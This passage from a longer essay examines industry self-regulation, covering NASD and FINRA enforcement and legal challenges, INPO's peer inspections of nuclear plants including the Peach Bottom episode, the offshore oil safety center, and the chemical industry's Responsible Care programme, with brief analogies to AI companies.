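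In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, and ordered it to change. The NASD had already begun to reorganise. People from outside the industry took most of the seats on its board, and one subsidiary ran the market while another regulated the members. Hearing officers with legal training would preside over disciplinary cases, although industry members would still make up most of each panel. The NASD also committed an extra $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including a record of every order from receipt to execution.

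The SEC also attacked the practice directly with new trading rules. Dealers now had to publicly display customers' orders that were priced better than their own quotes, as well as prices they had previously shown only on some private systems. Simaan and colleagues still found signs of anticompetitive behaviour after these changes.

In 1975, Congress gave the SEC a wider range of sanctions against self-regulatory bodies, so it could fit the penalty to the failure. Before then, the SEC could do little to a body that neglected its duties except change its rules or cancel its registration, and it rarely acted. A government agency's threat is not very believable when carrying it out would mean shutting down the industry's regulator.

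### Why an industry body goes easy on its members

Market makers' control of the NASD's committees explains part of its laxity. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows that an industry body has a motive to be lax even if no faction controls it. In the paper's model, the body decides how often to investigate brokers for fraud and how to punish them, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible.

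A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the logic. A client values a broker's service at 12, and the broker could steal 10 from the client by reporting a false loss. The industry body investigates with probability p. A thief who is caught loses both the stolen money and the fee, w. An honest broker earns w, while a dishonest one earns w + 10 if nobody investigates. The broker will therefore stay honest only if:

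w ≥ (1 − p)(w + 10), or w ≥ 10(1 − p)/p

If the body investigates 80% of the time, a fee of 2.5 is enough to keep the broker honest. If it investigates about 45% of the time, the fee has to be 12, the full value of the service to the client. Competition does not bring the fee down, because clients know that a cheaper broker would steal from them. A body that serves its members will therefore choose the 45% rate, which leaves all the brokers honest but expensive.

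Suppose a government agency could take over and investigate 80% of the time, at a cost to the client of 4. The client would pay 6.5 in total and be left with 5.5. To keep the agency out, the industry body has to offer clients at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than 6.5 and has to raise its investigation rate to about 61%. The agency makes the industry stricter without ever investigating anyone. If the agency's investigations cost the client 10 instead, clients would be better off without any service, so the threat of a takeover would have no effect and the industry body could go back to 45%.

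DeMarzo and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model, where the industry enforces its rules just enough to keep the government from stepping in. A laboratory test, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, bore out their predictions, including that oversight can largely offset the industry's market power even if the government investigates less efficiently. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), checks by an industry body can also make clients worse off, because they partly replace another deterrent that clients would otherwise have relied on, the damage to a broker's reputation.

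Nasdaq fits this account fairly well, because the NASD did nothing about the quoting practice until the government took an interest. But in the model, the government knows how strict the industry body is, whereas the SEC opened its formal inquiry only after two academics had studied the quotes and the press had covered the story.

### A scheme that banks could leave

In 2004 the SEC created a very different scheme for the largest investment banks, whose parent companies could volunteer for supervision. It already regulated the brokerage firms these companies owned, but it had no clear legal authority over the companies themselves. The SEC's own examiners inspected Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns, the Daily Herald reported. A bank could withdraw from the scheme whenever it chose.

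Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September. Later that month the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme. "Voluntary regulation does not work", he said in a statement, adding that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the programme from the start.

Cox had a reason to blame the design rather than his agency. According to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*, the SEC's inspector general criticised the agency that same day for missing repeated warning signs in its oversight of Bear Stearns. Legal authority would not have made the examiners more observant. Still, both explanations may be right, since an examiner has less reason to press a bank that can withdraw from supervision.

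His verdict is too broad if it covers every voluntary scheme. NASD membership was voluntary for 44 years, and for much of that time the NASD's rules had force because firms that left had to pay retail prices.

### FINRA's record

In 2007 the NASD took over the regulation of the New York Stock Exchange's member firms and became FINRA. It now oversees more than 3,000 firms. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these totals for its disciplinary work, some of which it does on behalf of exchanges:

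| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It keeps this money but restricts its use to purposes such as training and rebuilding its reserves. An analysis covered in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* counted ten fines of $1 million or more, down from 15 in 2024, and found that the compensation FINRA ordered for customers fell by 35% to about $15 million.

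Over the five years in the table, FINRA barred 1,102 people but expelled only 19 firms, or about one firm in 800 each year. The threat of expulsion could work so well that FINRA rarely has to carry it out, or FINRA could be reluctant to use it. The recent fall in cases is just as hard to interpret. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* offers some innocent explanations, including a shrinking number of firms and a strong stock market, which tends to produce fewer complaints. It also suggests that FINRA now prefers to have firms fix less serious problems rather than punish firms for them.

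InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives at small firms have long complained in private that FINRA picks on them because they lack the money and influence to fight back. They have an interest in saying so, and FINRA's totals don't separate small firms from large ones. But the complaint deserves some weight, because the SEC found in 1996 that the NASD had favoured its most powerful members in much the same way.

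### Is FINRA constitutional?

Compulsory membership and severe penalties make FINRA's rules binding, but they have also led to a series of lawsuits. Opponents argue that FINRA is unconstitutional either as a private company, because Congress has given it too much government power, or as part of the government, because its officers are not properly appointed and the president cannot control them. They gained another argument in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a person the SEC accuses of fraud has the right to a jury trial if the agency seeks a civil penalty.

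Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, has pursued the longest of these cases. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to leave the industry. Alpine and an affiliate sued FINRA that October, and their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) disputes that FINRA is really private. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop the conduct and tried to expel it through a faster procedure, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

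In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington blocked that attempt. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but left the broader questions open. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC can review such an expulsion before it takes effect.

The case then went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed it in April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and said Alpine had to take the eighth, about jury trials, directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). She reasoned that FINRA is a private body but answers to the SEC, which can change any of its rules and reverse its penalties. Alpine said it would appeal. Another lawyer who represents brokers told Financial Planning (*Alpine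 to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*) that SEC review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled and brokers have fewer chances to present evidence than in court.

Howell's reasoning relies heavily on the SEC's supervision of FINRA, because closer supervision strengthens FINRA's claim to be a lawful assistant to the government. But the jury argument may survive even close supervision. In 2026 a second federal appeals court rejected a challenge by Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage firm but had never registered with FINRA. He lost partly because he had not raised his constitutional arguments with the SEC first. The judges added that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. According to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), that remark could matter for the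 whole industry.

One of those judges, Eric Murphy, also questioned the usual defence of self-regulation, that brokers agree to the rules when they join. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains that he thought this argument made sense when brokers could choose whether to join an exchange, but much less since Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. The government may not be free to make people give up a jury trial as a condition of working in their profession, though Murphy did not decide the question.

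Two FINRA members, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, raised the issue again when they sued in Delaware in April 2026. They allege that FINRA's public accusations hurt them before any hearing, leading the firm that processed Sutter's trades to cut ties with it. They also allege that FINRA told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings that Boustead was managing. If they are right, an SEC decision to reverse a penalty may come too late to help a firm whose business partners leave as soon as FINRA accuses it.

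## Nuclear power: plant operators inspect one another after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The public reaction kept American utilities from expanding nuclear power for more than thirty years. That October, the presidential Kemeny Commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as follow strict government rules. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends engineers from one company to inspect another company's plants.

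Early INPO directors told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that by April and May of 1979 many of them had seen the need to help each other focus on safety. They admitted that until then they had equated safety with complying with regulations.

The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the industry's transformation, sums up the executives' new belief that if one badly run plant had a serious accident, the public and the government might not let the others keep operating. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quotes this description in its 2011 report, which examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

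The executives' fear was reasonable. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to abandon nuclear power (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). American utilities also had money at stake in one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, so they in effect insure one another, as the blogger Jack Devanney points out. These shared risks explain why the utilities founded INPO, but they could still have ignored its advice.

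### Why utilities listen to INPO

When the oil-spill commission studied INPO, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's own staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then took a week or two to write and review its report. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers ran the plant. They avoided checklists because these might have encouraged plants to tick boxes.

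INPO can find people who understand reactors because it pays what the industry pays. Utilities funded its 2010 budget of $99 million according to how many reactors each owned. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1 when the commission reported, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president tells the chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said the private session gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies may then lend staff to the struggling plant.

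INPO's grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance, which might move a stubborn executive when embarrassment doesn't. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners, covers damage to a plant, decontamination and lost power production. It can see the grades and charges plants with good ones less. A utility that leaves INPO must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will get equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had tried this by 2011, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did. Leaving INPO is therefore allowed but expensive, much as leaving the securities dealers' association was before 1983.

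The NRC backs this system with its power to shut a plant. It also carries out its own inspections and meets INPO four times a year. INPO normally shows a plant's assessment only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, but it notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems. The government supervises INPO much less closely than it supervises FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and INPO's president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives.

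### Peach Bottom

INPO built its reputation by helping to force out the management of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The most detailed record of the episode is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the utility's board in January 1988. The utility's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the utility's two top executives. The inspectors returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". When INPO presented its findings, the managers were so defensive that it sent another letter about them. In April 1986, after operators made an error with the control rods that regulate the reactor, Pate met the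 two executives privately in Philadelphia. By that autumn some things had improved, and INPO improved the grade to 4.

The NRC was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the utility $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and its senior staff official wrote to the utility's chief executive. The NRC's chairman met him privately that November.

Neither INPO nor the NRC had yet found the worst problems at the plant. In late 1986 the utility hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The engineers complained to the utility's management about the operators' behavior and, when nothing changed, told the NRC. The NRC confirmed that operators had slept on duty and, on 31 March 1987, ordered the utility to shut down both of the plant's working reactors.

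The NRC's account, in Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, traces the shutdown order to information that the NRC received that same month, which fits what Pate wrote about the engineers. This is more convincing than the oil-spill commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. The commission also writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom got a 5 after the December 1985 inspection and nobody ordered it to close for another fifteen months.

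INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the chief executive's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the utility sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with these advisers. Pate warned the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because the company's headquarters had not changed. In September INPO inspected the plant again and rated it 5 again. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

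The utility also resisted showing INPO the interviews from its internal investigation, and agreed only in December after Pate insisted. The interviews described rubber-band fights and video games in the control room, and at least one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The utility had removed operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate said this made scapegoats of the operators. He supplied copies of the letter for every board member and asked the utility to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

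Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the utility announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). A year later an NRC memo noted that there had been extensive personnel changes, from shift managers up to the chief executive, and that about half of the new managers came from outside the company. The NRC voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

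INPO had identified the main problem, weak management, more than two years before the shutdown. But it had spent those years talking to the two executives most responsible, who had little reason to act. Pate's letter reached people who could replace them, at a time when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. It is hard to say how much credit INPO and the NRC each deserve. In a later assessment, the NRC wrote that the utility produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

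### The plants became safer, but INPO may not be the reason

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The oil-spill commission found that by 2011 they were running more efficiently and making far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that their radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. The country has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who modelled INPO's effect in 1998 concluded that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Safety can pay for itself by preventing shutdowns. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

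INPO's effect is difficult to separate from other causes of change. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no plants outside it to compare with in the United States. After the accident the NRC also pushed for better control rooms and training, inspected plants more closely and demanded more detailed reports. Operators would probably have learned from experience without either body. A researcher might at least check whether a plant with a bad grade improves faster than one with a slightly better grade, but INPO doesn't publish the grades.

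Economists have had more success studying whether competition makes plants less safe. From the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government regulated sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes over the same period at the reactors that utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Their workers also received less radiation. This happened even though the reactors were producing more electricity. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that such sales raised output by 10 percentage points.

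Hausman's 2014 summary gives a plausible explanation. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses large profits whenever the plant is shut. Regulated utilities set prices to cover their costs and may have cared less about shutdowns. But she notes that her estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that will shut unsafe plants.

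The evidence that safety improved is weaker than it first appears. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of such studies. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant without the 2008 and 2009 data. The safest conclusion is that selling the reactors did not make them noticeably more dangerous. Neither study can measure INPO's effect, because both groups of reactors were subject to it.

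### Davis-Besse and the secret grades

In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Leaks from cracked tubes had corroded the lid, which is a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the owner to postpone the shutdown needed to check for cracks.

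A task force concluded that the near miss was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC, the plant's owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants. INPO is hard to excuse entirely, because it exists largely to spread such experience. Peer inspectors may also all overlook the same risk. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987, and the corrosion surprised the whole industry as well as the NRC.

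INPO keeps plants' grades secret and does not publish its reports, so the public cannot easily judge how well it does its job or test criticisms of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that INPO inspected some plants without enough rigour or scepticism, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak more openly to inspectors who keep what they hear confidential. It removes the plant's name when it shares lessons across the industry, and the closed session for chief executives is meant to bring out the facts without shaming anyone. This argument seems right for an operator who wants to report their own mistake, but it is less persuasive for senior managers. Philadelphia Electric's executives withheld information from INPO even though INPO had kept their secrets for three years,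 and they lost their jobs soon after Pate shared INPO's concerns with a wider audience. A sensible compromise might be to protect what individual workers say but publish a plant's grade if it stays low.

### Utilities had little reason to outpace one another

Most of INPO's members were not close rivals, an advantage that AI companies lack. In 1979 an American utility was typically a monopoly in its own region, and regulators set its prices to cover its costs. Philadelphia Electric could usually recover extra safety spending through its prices, and its customers could not switch to a utility in Georgia. It also lost no business by lending an engineer to a plant in another state.

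This makes a promise much easier to keep. In the repeated game described earlier, a company whose rival noticed cheating only a quarter of the time had to weight next round's profit at 0.8 or more to stay careful. If rushing for a round gains only 0.2 instead of 2, the required weight falls to 0.29, so even a fairly short-sighted company would keep its word.

Monopoly may also leave a utility with little reason to run its plant well, because its customers can't switch to another supplier. After the Peach Bottom shutdown, Philadelphia Electric had to replace the lost power and tried to recover the extra cost from its customers. The state's consumer advocate objected, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987). INPO's grades may have helped partly by giving utility executives something to compete over.

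INPO survived the arrival of competition in the late 1990s, but this is limited evidence that AI companies could inspect one another, because reactor owners compete less directly. The companies that bought the reactors compete mainly with fossil-fuel plants, and nuclear plants have usually been much cheaper to run, so one reactor's owner does not need to beat another's to sell its electricity. AI companies are all trying to build the better model, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival could learn a lot about how to build one. Embedded evaluators from an independent organisation would reduce this problem, but they might know less about AI development than INPO's borrowed engineers know about reactors.

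### An INPO for oil

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. That August, INPO's leaders explained their system to the presidential commission on the spill. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might recommend something similar for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The commission made that recommendation in January 2011.

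Oil companies resembled the utilities of 1979 in some ways. One company's accident had hurt them all, and they could easily afford an inspectorate. They also needed government permission to drill offshore, and the government could have made joining a safety body a condition. But drilling companies varied much more in size and technology than nuclear operators. They worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors, and the oil-spill commission thought they would need assurance that joint safety work wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims.

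The commission insisted above all that the new safety institute be entirely separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API). API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist and had resisted stricter regulation. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could meet.

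API created one itself, the Center for Offshore Safety. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the call for an independent body and suggested separating the center from API. The underlying report also called for compulsory membership for every company working offshore, according to WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The center's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member", but said non-members could use its tools too, the Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). Giving non-members access to the tools also gives companies less reason to join.

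The center has still done useful work. World Oil reported in 2022 that it accredited five firms to audit safety management systems and that its members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the center with strengthening those systems and spreading good practice, but says it hasn't gathered enough data. According to Safety+Health, a later National Academies report found that offshore work had become safer since 2010, but that there was "little evidence" that the industry was working together on its safety culture. Some of the improvement in safety may be due to the government, which set up a new safety regulator and made the management systems compulsory.

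The offshore oil industry copied INPO's audits but not the conditions that made utilities take them seriously. An oil company could stay out of the Center for Offshore Safety and keep drilling, whereas a utility that left INPO would have put its insurance at risk. The center also belonged to a lobby group that worked to resist regulation.

### Reactor start-ups that have yet to join

The newest companies in nuclear power resemble AI companies more than the utilities that founded INPO. Dozens of companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine took part in a government programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system that INPO had developed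 for much larger reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they haven't yet benefited from its help.

The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument may be fair for existing plants, but it is weak for start-ups that have never run a reactor and don't belong to the body that did much to build that culture.

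In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Others may follow when they have a reactor to insure, because insurers use INPO's practices to help decide whether to cover a plant and how much to charge.

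## Chemicals: a pledge without outside checks after Bhopal, and what changed when checks came

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies soon felt the effects, as insurers grew wary of anything to do with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. One broker said Bhopal had given insurers "an excuse to say no". Union Carbide's chairman called it an issue for the whole industry, a view that suited him but that his competitors shared. Dave Buzelli, a vice-president of Dow Chemical, recalled, "If another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

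The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Industry polls found that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone.

Chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body (the American Chemistry Council since 2000), launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. According to *Voluntary Codes*, Canada's association described Responsible Care as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking". Associations in many other countries copied it, though many let companies join the association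 without taking part in the programme.

### What the members promised

Every member of the American association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, chemical transport, and the safe use of products after sale. Together they listed more than 100 management practices.

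The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company also assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check them. An association publication said that companies "move at the pace that's right for them".

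The signature may still have done some good. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that it drew chief executives' attention to safety. Executives of leading companies also pressed the laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Nuclear executives used similar peer pressure, but they had grades from inspectors who had spent weeks studying each plant, while chemical executives had to rely mostly on what their competitors reported about themselves.

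The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled nobody for this. It had begun contacting slow members to offer help, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

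Expulsion would have been a weak threat anyway, because an expelled company could keep making and selling chemicals. It would lose its say in the association's lobbying, but Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that companies can get many of the benefits of lobbying without joining. The association also wanted as many members as possible, so expelling a large one would have hurt it. Securities dealers and nuclear utilities had much more to lose by leaving their industry bodies, since a dealer lost its wholesale discount and a utility put its insurance at risk.

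### Did the programme attract the worst polluters?

Such a programme in the chemical industry could suffer from adverse selection, because a badly run company may have more to gain from joining than a well-run one. If a member causes an accident and someone sues, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. And if nobody checks the members, outsiders can't tell the careless ones from the careful ones.

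King and Lenox studied about 1,500 American chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that plants have had to report since 1987. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant with the same number of employees in the same branch of the industry.

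Members' plants released more pollution than expected for their kind, and members tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a typical chemical firm had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5% for a firm whose plants were one standard deviation dirtier than average for their kind, and about 9% for a firm whose branches of the industry were one standard deviation dirtier than average. It was also about 9% for a firm one standard deviation larger than average.

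Responsible Care probably inherited most of its dirty members and then gave them little reason to leave. The association dates back to 1872, and its original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, which gave heavy polluters good reason to join. Many of the members in 1990 had probably joined before the programme existed, so these figures don't show that the programme itself attracted polluters. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They too were dirtier for their kind than the companies that stayed out, but the link was only about half as strong. King and Lenox also found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

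### Members did not cut pollution faster

A programme full of polluters could still succeed if it made them improve. King and Lenox tested this too, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. But the gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

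King and Lenox also compared total releases before and after the programme began. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it.

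The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought these results were hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. Some may join to learn from others because they find pollution hard to cut, which makes the programme look worse than it is, while others may join for the publicity when they were going to clean up anyway, which makes it look better. They also distrusted some of the data that King and Lenox had used to estimate plants' size in earlier years. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to report 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

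Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole while each plant pollutes separately. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing there has changed. If membership cuts pollution, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

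An early draft of their study, covering 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect. The estimate was compatible with anything from a 2% cut in pollution per employee to a 12% rise. The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of cuts.

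The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the estimate changed so much between versions of the study. The published version also relies partly on whether a company belonged to the association, a lobby group, before Responsible Care began. This method fails if early members were slower to clean up for some other reason, which is hard to rule out. The evidence that the programme did not reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

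The association gave a more positive account. Its progress report for 2000 gave an overview of its performance in areas such as energy efficiency and workers' health and safety, and included opinion research results, according to Trellis' *Responsible Care Progress Report 2000*. Such figures can show that members improved, but not that the programme caused the improvement. In the data for Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft, average toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by 2.6% a year at other plants. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms tend to improve faster whether or not they belong to the programme. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the advantage disappeared.

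### Members probably had fewer serious accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents, which were the reason for the programme. They followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but their plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore looked for something that made companies more likely to join without affecting how safe their plants were. They chose the share of a company's toxic releases that came under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut those releases anyway could keep the programme's promise on pollution at little extra cost. They argue that the equipment that removes such pollutants from a plant's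 exhaust does little to prevent falls or explosions.

With this correction, the programme appears to have made members much safer. The table gives estimates of yearly accidents at members' plants with and without the programme.

| Accidents per 100 members' plants each year | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Accidents related to process safety or the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
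| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The first row amounts to a 69% reduction in serious accidents, which would be remarkable for a programme with no inspectors. There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The reduction is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant at all. The estimate also implies that members' plants would otherwise have had accidents almost four times as often as non-members' plants actually did. The second row can't be right as it stands, because the accidents it counts are a subset of those in the first row and so can't outnumber them.

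Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, comparing members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. They estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year, less than a quarter of their other estimate. That would still be a useful improvement. Both methods suggest that members became safer, so the programme probably prevented some accidents, but nobody knows how many.

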